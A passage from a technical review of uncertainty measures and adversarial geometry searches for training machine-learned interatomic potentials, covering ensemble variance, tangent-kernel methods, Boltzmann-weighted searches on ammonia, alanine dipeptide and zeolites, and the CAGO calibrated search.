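| Ensemble variance | 50% | 0.825 | 48.03 | 6.17 |
| Evidential regression | 42% | 0.779 | 53.29 | 6.91 |
| Gaussian mixture | 33% | 0.904 | 50.17 | 8.35 |
| Mean-variance estimation | 25% | 0.693 | 53.56 | 10.80 |

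The differences in stability before the search come from how the networks were trained and, for the ensemble, from averaging five predictions. The uncertainty measures had not yet selected any data, so they did not cause these differences.

After two rounds, the share of stable simulations had risen by 52 percentage points for the mixture and by roughly 30 to 40 for the others. The mixture started lower than the ensemble, so its larger gain brought it to about 85%, within the ensemble's final range of 80% to 90%. The stability test was also lenient. Some of the mixture's later simulations contained unphysical angles of about 60° between the hydrogen atoms, but these passed because the atoms were about 0.8 ångströms apart, above the limit of 0.75.

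The researchers also computed the energy barrier for ammonia's inversion, in which the nitrogen atom passes through the plane of the three hydrogens. None of the methods predicted the energy curve accurately before the search, and only the ensemble did afterwards. The ensemble probably improved because most of its new geometries had energies below 30 kcal/mol, while the mixture's were concentrated between 70 and 90. Data on badly distorted molecules can keep a simulation from breaking down without improving predictions along the low-energy inversion path.

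The ensemble's results also suggest that its networks shared a large error. In the published version, five networks that differed only in their random starting weights each had a force error of about 1 kcal/mol/Å within the training energies and 49 to 53 above them. Averaging would have reduced the higher errors to about 23 if they had been independent, but the ensemble mean had an error of 48. The networks' disagreement still ranked the inputs well because it grew with the shared error, but it must have greatly understated that error.

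#### Silica glass

For silica glass, the preprint trained an ensemble of four networks on 1,590 structures of 699 atoms each, taken from simulations of heating, cooling, stretching and compression. All four measures ranked the test errors fairly well, but which one was best depended on the score used. Each round of the search then added 100 structures. Ten simulations at 2,500 kelvin, each planned to last a nanosecond, tested the result.

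With the initial training data, the simulations broke down early for every measure. After the first search round, the ensemble's simulations lasted much longer, while the mixture's improved less. Those using mean-variance estimation improved steadily, but none lasted one picosecond. Those using evidential regression did not improve. Its search had moved towards structures with lower energies than any in the training data, while the ensemble's search had found structures with moderate energies and very large forces.

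After the second round, the ensemble's and the mixture's simulations became shorter again, although both models had more training data and lower test errors. Tan and colleagues conclude that the quality of new data matters more than the amount.

The researchers used the same step size for every uncertainty measure and allowed for differences in gradient by letting searches run longer where necessary. A step size that suits a smooth variance may not suit a ratio that changes by orders of magnitude, so poor tuning could explain part of evidential regression's failure.

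#### Test sets that came from a search

The ammonia test sets, and the whole silica test set in the preprint, came from uncertainty-seeking searches during earlier trials of the same project. For silica, the researchers had also kept the two structures with the largest forces in each energy range. In the published version, most of the silica test set consists of frames from the hottest and most strongly deformed simulations, and apparently 101 structures from the search remain.

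This choice probably inflates the rank correlations. A search collects inputs where models are uncertain, so it leaves out many inputs where they agree on a wrong answer, which are the cases where ranking by uncertainty fails. The test inputs also have energies so far above those in the training data that any measure that increases with distortion will do well. If ensemble variance guided the earlier searches, as it did in Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues' original work, the comparison may also favour the ensemble.

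The large drops in test error on ammonia have a similar problem, because the new training data and the test data came from the same kind of search. Simulation stability and the inversion barrier are better evidence because they do not depend on these test sets. Both favour the ensemble overall, though part of its advantage comes from averaging its predictions rather than from measuring uncertainty better.

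### Distances in tangent features

Another way to get an uncertainty from one trained network is to ask how freely its weights could change without spoiling its fit to the training data. Let θ stand for the weights, and let

φ(x) = ∇_θ E(x; θ)

be the gradient of the predicted energy with respect to them. These numbers are the tangent features of the input, and the product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) of the features of two inputs is called the neural tangent kernel. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *AdaptNTK*, define the uncertainty as

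U(x) = λ φ(x)ᵀ (C + λI)⁻¹ φ(x), with C = Σ_i φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant.

Each principal direction of C contributes λc²/(s² + λ) to U, where c is the component of the new input's features along that direction and s² is the sum of the squared components of the training features. With λ = 1 and c = 2, the contribution is 4 if the training data have no component in that direction, but 0.04 if s² is 99. In the first case, changing the weights in that direction would alter the prediction at x but, to a first approximation, leave every training prediction unchanged, so the data do not determine the prediction at x.

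U does not depend on the correct answers, so a developer can update it as soon as an input is selected, before the reference has labelled it. If x* is the selected input and V(x, x*) = λ φ(x)ᵀ(C + λI)⁻¹φ(x*), the new value is

U_new(x) = U(x) − V(x, x*)²/(λ + U(x*)).

After the update, inputs similar to x* lose most of their uncertainty, which keeps a batch from filling with near-duplicates. On Transition-1X, a data set of molecules undergoing chemical reactions, updating reduced the final force error to about 1.2 kcal/mol/Å, compared with about 3 without it.

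A network has too many weights to store C directly, so Ananth and Yue compress the features with a random projection. They found no clear benefit from keeping 2,048 numbers per input instead of 128. One selection cycle on Transition-1X took 2,423 seconds with their method, compared with 6,225 seconds for an ensemble of three.

On rMD17, the Spearman correlation of U with the force error was 0.683, slightly above the three-member ensemble's 0.642. The two methods were practically equal in another test, which removed the most uncertain inputs first and tracked the error of the rest. AdaptNTK's main advantage over an ensemble is therefore that it needs less computation. Evidential regression reached only 0.302, the lowest of five methods, although it had been the best at ranking errors on rMD17 in the experiments of Tan and colleagues. The two studies used different types of network and different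 training, so the reversal suggests that such rankings do not carry over well between set-ups.

Tangent features of the energy relate to force errors only indirectly. Varga-Umbrich, Weller-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPs*, therefore use the derivative of the forces with respect to the weights,

∇_θ F = −∇_θ ∇_r E,

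where r stands for the atomic positions. They take the root mean square over the atoms to get one list of features per structure, which they can combine with the energy features. To limit memory, they compute the features for only a small block of the network's weights.

They tested these features on 200,000 structures from OC20, a data set of molecules on catalyst surfaces. Starting from 2,000 labelled structures, each method chose 1,250 more in each of six rounds. The combined energy and force features gave the lowest errors on every measure, while committees of three networks were the weakest methods apart from random choice. But choosing the structures with the highest uncertainty, without a step that spreads the choices over different kinds of structure, was no better than random choice, or only barely better.

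The force features did not help on three data sets of reacting molecules, where features of the energy alone did about as well or better. Averaged over the learning process, a committee that used force disagreement had the lowest force errors on two of the three. On the third data set, a committee that used energy disagreement did worse than random choice for most of the process.

### Bayesian potentials and ensembles of pretrained models

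An ensemble is harder to build when one network is already very expensive to train. Coscia and colleagues instead add random noise to the weights of a single network:

ω = θ + ε|θ|, ε ~ N(0, a(x)),

where ω is the noisy weight and a second, small network learns how much noise a(x) suits each input. The variance of the predictions over repeated draws is the uncertainty. Only one model needs training, but the tests on silica used 100 draws to get a sample average, so measuring the uncertainty costs much more than making a single prediction. A gradient search would have to hold the draws fixed while it takes a step, or its direction would be noisy.

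On the smaller ammonia test set, the rank correlation was 0.863, which falls between the ensemble's value and the mixture's. On silica, Coscia and colleagues adapted a large pretrained potential called Orb and got a rank correlation of 0.602, below the 0.676 of a four-member ensemble. The sizes of the adapted model's uncertainties matched the errors much better than the ensemble's did, but the ranking of uncertainties matters more for choosing which inputs to label.

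*Uncertainty-aware Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials via Learned Functional Perturbations* (Zaghen, Zhdanov and colleagues, 2026) also turns a single potential into one with random outputs, and trains it with a score that rewards the whole predicted distribution for matching the correct answer. It reports a rank correlation of 0.84 on silica, against 0.75 for the method of Coscia and colleagues on the same pretrained potential. Coscia and colleagues had themselves published 0.602, so the two set-ups probably differ, and only comparisons within each paper are reliable.

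Developers can also build an ensemble from potentials that other groups have already trained. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, combined eleven large pretrained potentials of different designs. For each potential k, they found the atom whose force differed most from the average force ⟨F_j⟩, then combined these differences:

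U = √( Σ_k w_k [max_j |F_j,k − ⟨F_j⟩|]² ).

Each weight w_k is inversely proportional to its potential's typical force error, and the weights add up to one. This ensemble needs no new training, but every evaluation requires running eleven large models. Models of different designs are also less likely to share errors caused by their design, though they can still share errors from common training data.

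The rank correlation between U and the force error was 0.87 on more than a million inorganic structures from the OMat24 data set. With equal weights, it was at most 0.82. Liu and colleagues chose the number of models using these same structures, so 0.87 may be slightly too high. But they found similar correlations on other data, with 0.92 for metals and alloys, 0.88 for inorganic compounds and 0.82 for a mixed group including carbon and battery materials. Large values of U also flagged 113 tungsten structures that a search might well produce, including pairs of atoms and structures with atoms pushed very close together.

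Orb's own confidence output also had a rank correlation of 0.87 on OMat24. But at a given confidence level, the actual error varied by up to a factor of 100, and some structures with moderate confidence had very large errors. Uncertainty measures with the same rank correlation can therefore have very different risks of missing a severe failure.

### Which measures have guided a search

Most of the evidence for the newer measures comes from ranking existing structures. For each measure, the table lists the derivatives a gradient search would need and how the works discussed here used that measure.

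| Measure | Models to train | Derivatives needed for the search | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble force variance | Several | Second derivatives of the energy | Input search (Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues; Tan and colleagues) |
| Mean-variance estimation | One | First derivatives of the predicted variance | Input search (Tan and colleagues) |
| Evidential regression | One | First derivatives of ν, α and β | Input search (Tan and colleagues) |
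| Gaussian mixture | One, plus the mixture | First derivatives of the latent features | Input search (Tan and colleagues) |
| Energy tangent features | One | Second derivatives, by weights and positions | Selection from a fixed pool (Ananth and Yue) |
| Force tangent features | One | Third derivatives, by weights and positions | Selection from a fixed pool (Varga-Umbrich and colleagues) |
| Bayesian force variance | One | Second derivatives of the energy, or first derivatives of directly predicted forces | Ranking of given structures (Coscia and colleagues) |
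| Ensemble of pretrained potentials | None | Second derivatives of the energy, or first derivatives of directly predicted forces | Ranking of given structures (Liu and colleagues) |

Automatic differentiation can compute all of these derivatives if the models are smooth enough, so the newer measures could in principle guide a search. The third derivatives would make each step require more computation, but a search needs far fewer evaluations than scoring a pool of 200,000 structures.

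An uncertainty measure that ranks errors well on a fixed pool may not guide a gradient search well. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, evidential regression ranked the errors on rMD17 best, but following its gradient on silica produced data that did not improve the simulations. Showing that AdaptNTK or an ensemble of pretrained potentials can do better would require following its gradient, running reference calculations on the structures found, retraining the potential on them, and testing it in a simulation.

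## The search step by step, and its first tests

In 2021, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues applied all of these steps to interatomic potentials. The MIT News article *Using adversarial attacks to refine molecular energy predictions* calls their work the first use of adversarial attacks to find molecular geometries.

### One round of the search

Each round has eight steps:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the current data. The tests below used five networks with different starting weights. In the molecular tests, each network also trained on a different split of the data.
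2. Choose seeds, the known inputs from which the searches start.
3. Give each seed a small random displacement δ, typically about 0.01 ångströms in each coordinate.
4. Change δ step by step so that the networks disagree more about the forces, with a weight that holds down the predicted energy.
5. Merge results that are nearly identical.
6. Drop results on which the networks disagree too little.
7. Label the remaining results with the reference.
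8. Add them to the data and start the next round.

Without the random displacement in step 3, all searches from the same seed would follow the same path. The displacement matters most when there are few seeds. In the ammonia test below, every search started from the same geometry, so only the random displacements made the searches differ.

A program can run many searches at once, so steps 5 and 6 reduce the number of results that need reference calculations, which take far more computing time than the search itself. To find duplicates, the researchers group structures whose atomic positions differ by a root mean square deviation within a chosen limit. Step 6 is necessary because a search can stop at a small local peak of the objective close to the training data, where the networks already predict well.

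The threshold in step 6 is the 80th percentile of the force variance on the training data, so about a fifth of the training inputs exceed it. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues chose this value after a test on a one-dimensional energy curve with two wells. Most points outside the training set had a force variance above the 70th percentile of the training points. The energy variance separated the two groups less well, with some outside points as low as the 20th percentile. Larger variances generally came with larger errors, but some points with a high variance had accurate predictions because the networks had interpolated well across a gap in the data. An input that exceeds the threshold is therefore only a candidate failure. Cezar and colleagues later noted that little was known about the actual errors on structures found this way, and developed a search that aims for a chosen error.

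### The objective and the temperature

The simplest objective is the force variance σ_F², but it can keep growing as the atoms move into absurd positions. One remedy is to cap the size of δ. However, the same displacement can raise the energy a great deal if it compresses a bond, or hardly at all if it turns part of a molecule. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues therefore limit the energy instead, by multiplying the variance by a Boltzmann weight:

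L(δ) = p(X_δ) σ_F²(X_δ), with p(X_δ) = (1/Q) exp(−Ē(X_δ)/kT).

Here X_δ is the displaced input and Ē is the mean of the energies that the networks predict for it. Q is the sum of exp(−E/kT) over the labelled data. It stays constant during a round, so it doesn't change where the maximum lies, but it keeps p within a range that a computer can handle. The search then updates the displacement by gradient ascent:

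δ⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = δ⁽ⁱ⁾ + α ∂L/∂δ,

where i counts the steps and α sets their size.

The product rule shows what drives the search. Since the mean force F̄ is minus the gradient of Ē,

∂L/∂δ = p (∇σ_F² + σ_F² F̄/kT).

The first term pushes the atoms towards more disagreement, while the second pulls them along the mean force towards lower predicted energy, as in a simulation. The search settles where the two terms cancel.

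The temperature T sets the balance between them. It is a setting of the search and need not match the temperature of any simulation. At room temperature, kT is about 0.6 kcal/mol, but the main molecular tests set it to 20 kcal/mol, which corresponds to about 10,000 kelvin. At that setting, a geometry 20 kcal/mol above another has 37% of the lower one's weight. At room temperature it would have practically none. For ammonia, the researchers chose this high value so that the disagreement about the forces, rather than the temperature, would limit the search.

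### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an ensemble has two models of the energy of a single particle at position x:

E₁ = x² and E₂ = x² + 0.2x³.

They agree at x = 0, the bottom of the well. Their forces are −2x and −2x − 0.6x², so each force differs from the mean by 0.3x². Dividing by M − 1 = 1, the force variance is

σ_F² = 2 × (0.3x²)² = 0.18x⁴.

This grows without limit in both directions, so a search on the variance alone never stops.

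The mean energy is Ē = x² + 0.1x³. Leaving out Q, which doesn't affect the result, the weighted objective is

L(x) = 0.18x⁴ exp(−(x² + 0.1x³)/kT).

The maximum of L is also the maximum of its logarithm. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

4/x − (2x + 0.3x²)/kT = 0, or 2x² + 0.3x³ = 4kT.

For positive x, the solution is x = 1.29 at kT = 1 and x = 2.42 at kT = 4, so a higher temperature lets the search go further from the well. With kT = 1 and α = 1, a search that starts at x = 1 moves to 1.10, then to 1.18, and approaches 1.29 in ever smaller steps.

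On the negative side, the second model's energy eventually falls without limit, which lowers the mean too. The table shows the effect at kT = 1.

| x | E₁ | E₂ | Mean energy | Force variance | Weighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 0.00012 |
| 1.29 | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.88 | 0.50 | 0.076 |
| −1.63 | 2.66 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| −6.33 | 40.1 | −10.7 | 14.7 | 289 | 0.00012 |
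| −10 | 100 | −100 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The objective has a local maximum at x = −1.63 and falls to a minimum at about x = −6.33, beyond which it rises without limit. At x = −10, the mean energy is as low as at the bottom of the well, so the weight no longer holds the search back. If the first model is correct, the true energy there is 100 and the true weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰. The weight depends on the models' predictions, so it is least reliable where those predictions are least reliable. The search can therefore be drawn to a low-energy region that exists only in the models.

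At kT = 1, a search that starts near the well and takes small steps is safe because it stops at −1.63. Once kT is above about 3.3, the equation for the maximum has no negative solution, because 2x² + 0.3x³ never exceeds 13.2 for negative x. At kT = 4, the objective therefore has no peak to the left of zero, and a search that starts there never converges. The same temperature still gives a sensible maximum at 2.42.

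Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues trained an ensemble on one-dimensional data from the energy 5x⁴ − 10x² + 1.5x, which rises steeply on both sides. In the second and third rounds, the predicted energy became negative far from the data, and the objective grew towards infinity there. They limited how far the search could move by fixing the number of steps. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent that rescales each step according to recent gradients, so a coordinate usually moved by no more than about α per step.

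A search that enters a false low-energy region can still help, because the reference calculation reveals the true energy and retraining can then correct the models. But if the true energy is extremely high, the new data point may be useless or even interfere with training.

### Temperature in large structures

The Boltzmann weight uses the energy of the whole structure, so the same temperature allows less energy per atom in a larger structure. Without the cubic term in the mean energy, the maximum in the example would lie at x² = 2kT, where the energy is 2kT. In many dimensions, the total energy at the maximum would still be 2kT if the energy grew with the square of the distortion and the variance with its fourth power. At kT = 20 kcal/mol, this total is 40 kcal/mol, an average of 10 kcal/mol per atom in ammonia (four atoms) and 0.13 kcal/mol per atom in a structure of 300 atoms.

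The search can put most of the distortion into the few atoms about which the networks disagree, instead of spreading the energy evenly. A temperature chosen for a small molecule will not have the same effect on a crystal, and a developer would have to check the energies of the structures found.

### Moving angles instead of atoms

In many molecules, the important changes are rotations about bonds. Turning one end of a molecule by 120° requires many atoms to move together along arcs, some by several ångströms. A search that moves each atom separately can find disagreement much sooner by stretching or squeezing bonds, and the rising energy may then stop it before it has rotated any part of the molecule.

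Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues therefore also let the search change collective variables, such as bond-rotation angles. This requires a differentiable function that takes a seed geometry and a change δ in the angles and returns the new position r_i of every atom i. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to an angle:

∂L/∂δ = Σ_i (∂L/∂r_i) · (∂r_i/∂δ).

The last factor is the direction in which the rotation moves atom i. The formula sums the effect of each atom's movement on the objective, so the search uses one derivative per angle instead of three per atom.

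Many geometries share the same two angles, so the angles alone don't determine the atomic positions. The seed supplies the remaining details. The function rotates the chosen parts of the seed and leaves its bond lengths unchanged.

Rotation also can't pull a molecule apart, since an angle returns to its starting value after a full turn. But it can push two parts of the molecule into each other, which makes the energy extremely high. The method also requires knowing beforehand which variables matter, because a search over two angles will not find a failure that depends on a third.

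### The four tests

The tests ranged from a two-variable formula to crystals of several hundred atoms. In the table, the greatest movement is the number of steps times α, which is roughly the farthest Adam can move one coordinate.

| Test | Reference | Starting data | kT | Greatest movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double well | Exact formula | Random points in one well | 5 (units of the formula) | 600 × 0.003 = 1.8 |
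| Ammonia | DFT | 78 geometries | 20 kcal/mol | 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 Å |
| Alanine dipeptide | Classical force field | 10,000 geometries | 20 kcal/mol | 300 × 0.005 = 1.5 radians (86°) |
| Molecules in zeolites | DFT | About 17,500 geometries | 20 kcal/mol | 200 × 0.01 = 2 Å |

The researchers filtered out duplicates and low-uncertainty inputs in the double-well test, but did not remove duplicates in the three molecular tests.

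### The double well

The first test used the energy

E(x, y) = 10x⁴ − 10x² + 2x + 4y².

This has a deep well near x = −0.75, with an energy of −3.96, and a shallower one near x = 0.65, with an energy of −1.14. The barrier between them reaches about 0.10. The starting data were random points with an energy below −2, so they all lay in the deeper well.

The first ensemble predicted only one of the two wells. A simulation using it would have missed the second well, but the networks disagreed strongly about the region where that well lies. At kT = 5, the top of the barrier has 44% of the weight of the well's bottom, so the search could cross the barrier. After several rounds, the ensemble reproduced both wells and the barrier.

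For comparison, the researchers replaced the gradient search with random displacements. They moved each coordinate of known points by up to 1.0 in either direction, because smaller displacements often landed in the same well. They applied the same two filters and kept up to 20 points per round. They ran more than 100 independent loops of each method, with different starting conditions.

The median final error was two to three times as large with random displacements, although that method had collected more data. Schwalbe-Koda's *Tutorial* gives a factor of about three. The randomly displaced points also had a median energy about ten times as high.

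The search did better than the baseline even though the baseline had as many rounds, more data and the same uncertainty filter. With over 100 loops, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the search also used the gradient and the energy weight, which the baseline lacked. Many random displacements landed outside the square in which the researchers measured the error. The energy rises steeply there, so those points contributed little. Rejecting random points with a high predicted energy would have shown how much the gradient contributes by itself.

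The gradient may also matter less in this test than in real applications, because random displacements in two dimensions can find most directions by luck. They rarely can with hundreds of coordinates, as Cubuk and Schoenholz's test on silica showed.

### Ammonia

The ammonia test started with 78 geometries that the researchers had made by displacing the molecule along its natural vibrations, at temperatures from 250 to 750 kelvin. Each round added 30 geometries, found by searching from the lowest-energy geometry and labelled with DFT. Two rounds brought the total to 138 geometries.

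One test was to predict the energy barrier for ammonia's inversion, which the first ensemble underestimated by about 1 kcal/mol. After one round, the error was below 0.25 kcal/mol, although nobody had added the inversion path to the training data. An ensemble trained on random distortions overestimated the barrier, and its networks' predictions differed more, even near the lowest-energy geometry.

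The researchers then ran 100 simulations of 5 picoseconds at each of six temperatures from 500 to 1,000 kelvin. They counted a simulation as unphysical if the distance between two hydrogen atoms fell below 0.80 ångströms or rose above 2.55 ångströms, or if the predicted energy fell below that of the ground state. The percentages in the table come from the workshop version by Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues.

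| Training data | Geometries | Stable simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 78 | 0% |
| After one round of searches | 108 | 41% |
| After two rounds of searches | 138 | 83% |
| Random distortions of up to 0.3 Å | 30 or 100 | 63% |

The comparison between 83% and 63% is less fair than the one for the double well. The random set was smaller than the final searched set and seems to have lacked the 78 starting geometries. The researchers suggest that those geometries probably explain why all of their searched ensembles were much more accurate below 5 kcal/mol than the random one. The paper also describes the random distortions inconsistently. It gives their sizes as 0.1 and 0.3 ångströms, but then assigns the sample counts, 30 and 100, to sizes of 0.3 and 1.0. The random set is the smaller one under either description.

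The random ensemble also came from a single batch of distortions, while the best searched ensemble had gone through two rounds. After one round, the searched ensemble was less stable than the random one (41% against 63%), although it had at least as many geometries. The search's advantage appeared only in the second round, when it could use what the networks had learned from the first.

The ammonia test shows that 60 new DFT calculations can turn a potential that always fails into one that usually runs for 5 picoseconds without failing. It does not show that searching works better than random distortion given the same amount of data. A fair baseline would add 30 random distortions to the same 78 geometries, retrain, and repeat. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues published the geometries, energies and forces, so other researchers could run this comparison.

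The starting value of 0% also depends on the networks, which were SchNet models in this test. With Tan and colleagues' PaiNN ensemble, half of the simulations were stable before any search, though under slightly different criteria.

Random distortions of up to 0.1 ångströms gave geometries very similar to the starting data. Distortions of up to 0.3 ångströms gave more varied geometries, but several had very high energies. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues expect this trade-off to worsen as the number of atoms grows. The searches found strongly distorted molecules with more moderate energies. On a map of symmetrical geometries, the ensemble after two rounds was more accurate than the random one up to 40 kcal/mol. The random ensemble was slightly better at higher energies, which ordinary simulations rarely reach.

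As the networks learned the low-energy region, their disagreement there shrank, and later searches moved from moderate to higher energies. Some searches with the third ensemble, for example, pushed the hydrogen atoms towards each other, and the weight at kT = 20 kcal/mol was too weak to prevent this. Keeping the temperature fixed will therefore tend to produce less realistic geometries in later rounds.

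### Alanine dipeptide

Alanine dipeptide is a molecule of 22 atoms whose shape depends mainly on two rotation angles, φ and ψ. In this test, the networks learned to reproduce OPLS, a classical force-field formula, rather than quantum-mechanical results. The starting data were 10,000 snapshots from 320 nanoseconds of simulation at 1,200 kelvin.

Each round ran 50 searches over the two angles. The researchers discarded results with extremely high energies, such as those above 200 kcal/mol, because they disturb training. Seven rounds would add at most 350 geometries, or 3.5% of the starting data.

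To test the result, the researchers started simulations from 324 combinations of the two angles. Many runs with the first ensemble soon broke down, despite its large training set. With the seventh ensemble, simulations from many starting angles stayed stable for longer, but those starting near φ = ψ = 0 still failed. Parts of the molecule collide there, and the researchers had discarded the data that could have been used to train the networks on that region. The networks' predictions still differed there, so later searches could return to the region and produce more data that would be discarded.

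Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues ran three rounds of searches that moved every atom separately, starting each round from 700 seeds. The new geometries enlarged the training data by about 20%, but their angles stayed close to those of the seeds, and simulations became no more stable. When the researchers ran such searches after seven rounds of angle searches, simulations stayed stable for much longer. They concluded that angle searches find new shapes and that all-atom searches then add varied vibrations around them.

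The two kinds of search also differed in their settings. The all-atom searches used kT = 3 kcal/mol instead of 20, and their 80 steps of 0.005 could move a coordinate by only about 0.4 ångströms, while the searches over angles could turn an angle by up to 86°. Part of the failure may come from these tighter limits rather than from moving atoms separately.

This test also had no random baseline. With only two angles, labelling a regular grid would be a simple alternative. The 324 combinations used to test the simulations cover both angles in 20° steps, and labelling them all would take about as many reference calculations as the searches did. The improved stability shows that data on new angles help, but a grid might have helped as much. The search would have a clearer advantage with more angles, because 20° steps over six angles would give 34 million combinations.

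Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues also tried the search on ANI, a set of potentials that another group had trained and published. For methane, ammonia, water and alanine dipeptide, it found high-uncertainty configurations that a simulation could plausibly reach. Alanine dipeptide was not in ANI's training data. The search can therefore use existing models, provided there are several and a program can differentiate their outputs with respect to the inputs.

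For alanine dipeptide, the researchers noticed that the force disagreement resembled the artificial potentials used to push simulations over barriers. They suggested using uncertainty as a collective variable, an idea Tan, Dietschreit and Gómez-Bombarelli (2025) later pursued in *Enhanced sampling of robust molecular datasets with uncertainty-based collective variables*.

### Molecules in zeolites

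The journal version added a much larger test on zeolites, crystals that have molecule-sized pores and are used in catalysis and gas separation. The researchers placed 107 molecules in 66 pure-silica zeolites and selected combinations with fewer than 350 atoms, which gave 543 starting arrangements.

The starting data contained about 17,500 DFT calculations. Of these, 7,647 were on structures randomly distorted by up to 0.2 ångströms, 9,184 came from simulations that used DFT directly, and the rest were on empty zeolites. Even so, 23% of simulations with a single network were unstable, as were 20% of those with five networks.

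The test compared two ways of adding data. In the conventional method, the researchers used a single network to run a 5-picosecond simulation at 600 kelvin from each arrangement, and saved ten frames from the last 2 picoseconds. After they removed frames with very high energies, 4,879 remained. In the other method, they ran one search from each arrangement for a structure on which five networks disagreed, which gave 543 new structures. They labelled both sets with DFT, retrained the networks once and tested them in simulations at 1,000 kelvin.

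| Method | Networks | New DFT calculations | Unstable before | Unstable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation frames | 1 | 4,879 | 23% | 8% |
| Uncertainty-seeking search | 5 | 543 | 20% | 3% |

Each of the extra calculations took hundreds of hours of processor time, according to MIT News. Even at 100 hours each, running 4,336 fewer would save more than 430,000 hours, far more than a developer is likely to need to train four additional networks.

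The two methods differ in the number of networks as well as in the data. MIT News gives a starting success rate of around 80% for both, so its figures don't show this difference. Before retraining, averaging five networks had already lowered the failure rate from 23% to 20%. If averaging lowered the rate by the same proportion after retraining, five networks trained on the simulation frames would fail about 7% of the time. That is still more than twice the searched ensemble's 3%, but the estimate relies on only one retraining per method.

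The conventional method could also be less wasteful than the ninefold difference in data suggests. Ten frames from the last 2 picoseconds of one simulation resemble one another, and the researchers labelled them without checking whether the network was uncertain about them. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out frames with low uncertainty would reduce the number of DFT calculations. Isolating the effect of the search would require retraining five networks on 543 high-uncertainty frames and comparing their failure rate with 3%.

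The zeolite test also lacked a new random baseline, but more small random distortions would probably have helped less than the search did. The starting data already included 7,647 of them, about 14 for each arrangement, and the simulations were still unreliable. A single search for each arrangement then removed most of the remaining failures. Larger random distortions might have reached new configurations, but in structures of this size many would have had very high energies.

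## Aiming the search at a chosen size of error

A search that maximizes uncertainty does not let the developer control how wrong the model will be on the inputs it finds. The Boltzmann weight limits only their predicted energy, and some of the structures found for alanine dipeptide were too extreme to train on.

Extreme structures can disturb training because the loss squares the errors. One force error of 10 eV/Å (electronvolts per ångström) adds as much to the loss as 10,000 errors of 0.1 eV/Å, so training may improve predictions for one pair of colliding atoms at the expense of thousands of ordinary ones. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues write that it is unclear whether a network can predict such high-energy states and the ground state equally well. They add that the network may not need to, since ordinary simulations cannot cross barriers that high.

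The uncertainty is also hardest to interpret far from the training data. There, the disagreement depends on how each network happens to extrapolate, and few labelled examples exist to show how that disagreement relates to the error.

Cezar and colleagues therefore developed Calibrated Adversarial Geometry Optimization (CAGO), which searches for structures where the model's error is close to a size the user chooses, such as 200 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström). With a moderate target, the error should be large enough for the model to improve by training on the structures, while the structures remain ordinary enough for it to learn from. The correct answer isn't available during the search, so CAGO first has to convert disagreement into an expected error.

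### Converting disagreement into an expected error

CAGO rescales the disagreement σ with a power law:

σ_cal = a σᵇ.

The constants a and b are fitted to labelled structures that the networks did not train on, so as to make the networks' errors on those structures most likely. The loss is the same as in mean-variance estimation, with σ_cal² as the variance, but the networks stay unchanged.

In one test on water, the fit for the forces gave a = 0.609 and b = 0.506, with σ in eV/Å. The table applies this formula to several disagreements.

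| Disagreement (meV/Å) | Expected error (meV/Å) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 5.9 |
| 30 | 103 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 190 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 331 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 609 | 0.6 |

Raw disagreement underestimated the error in this test, especially where the networks nearly agreed. It leaves out the error that the networks share, as the ambiguity decomposition implies. Calibration adds a typical amount of shared error, learned from the labelled examples, but it cannot detect an unusually large shared error in a new structure.

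The last row of the table shows the danger of using the formula outside the range of its data. Above about 370 meV/Å, the formula gives an expected error smaller than the disagreement, which is impossible for the individual networks because their root mean square error is at least as large as their disagreement. A search with a target of 400 meV/Å would stop at a disagreement of about 436 meV/Å, so it would overshoot the target even if the networks shared no error.

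A calibrated uncertainty also describes only the typical size of an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 meV/Å, about a third exceed 200 in magnitude, about 5% exceed 400, and some are close to zero. CAGO can therefore control the root mean square error over many atoms, but not the error on a particular atom. Heid, Schörghuber and colleagues (2024), in *Spatially Resolved Uncertainties for Machine Learning Potentials*, likewise found that uncertainty correlated strongly with error only after they combined it over groups of atoms.

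A single power law is the same for all atoms, but the same disagreement may mean a larger error for an atom at a surface than for one inside a liquid. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2026), in *Flexible uncertainty calibration for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, let the calibration depend on each atom's surroundings and report narrower error ranges with negligible extra computation. *Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling for the Efficient Generation of Datasets* (2026) instead calibrates during training, using a loss that penalizes uncertainties that do not match the errors. Its networks share all weights except those in the last layer.

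All of these methods learn from labelled structures, but a search looks for structures unlike them. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, reliable calibration is largely unsolved for unlabelled candidates, which is where it matters for choosing data.

### Searching for the target

CAGO changes a structure to minimize

L = Σ_i (σ_cal,i − τ)²,

where σ_cal,i is the expected force error of atom i and τ is the target. An atom contributes to L whether its expected error is too low or too high, so the search raises the uncertainty of some atoms and lowers that of others.

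The sum over atoms also penalizes concentrating all the uncertainty in one atom. Suppose a structure has two atoms and the target is 200 meV/Å. Expected errors of 0 and 400 average to the target but give L = 200² + 200² = 80,000, while expected errors of 200 and 200 give L = 0. A search that maximizes the average variance would favor the first pair.

The user can add a penalty on the average size of the predicted forces to discourage structures in which atoms press hard against each other. The reference calculation is often difficult or impossible to complete for these structures. According to the supplement by Cezar and colleagues, a moderate penalty avoided them and left the errors largely unchanged.

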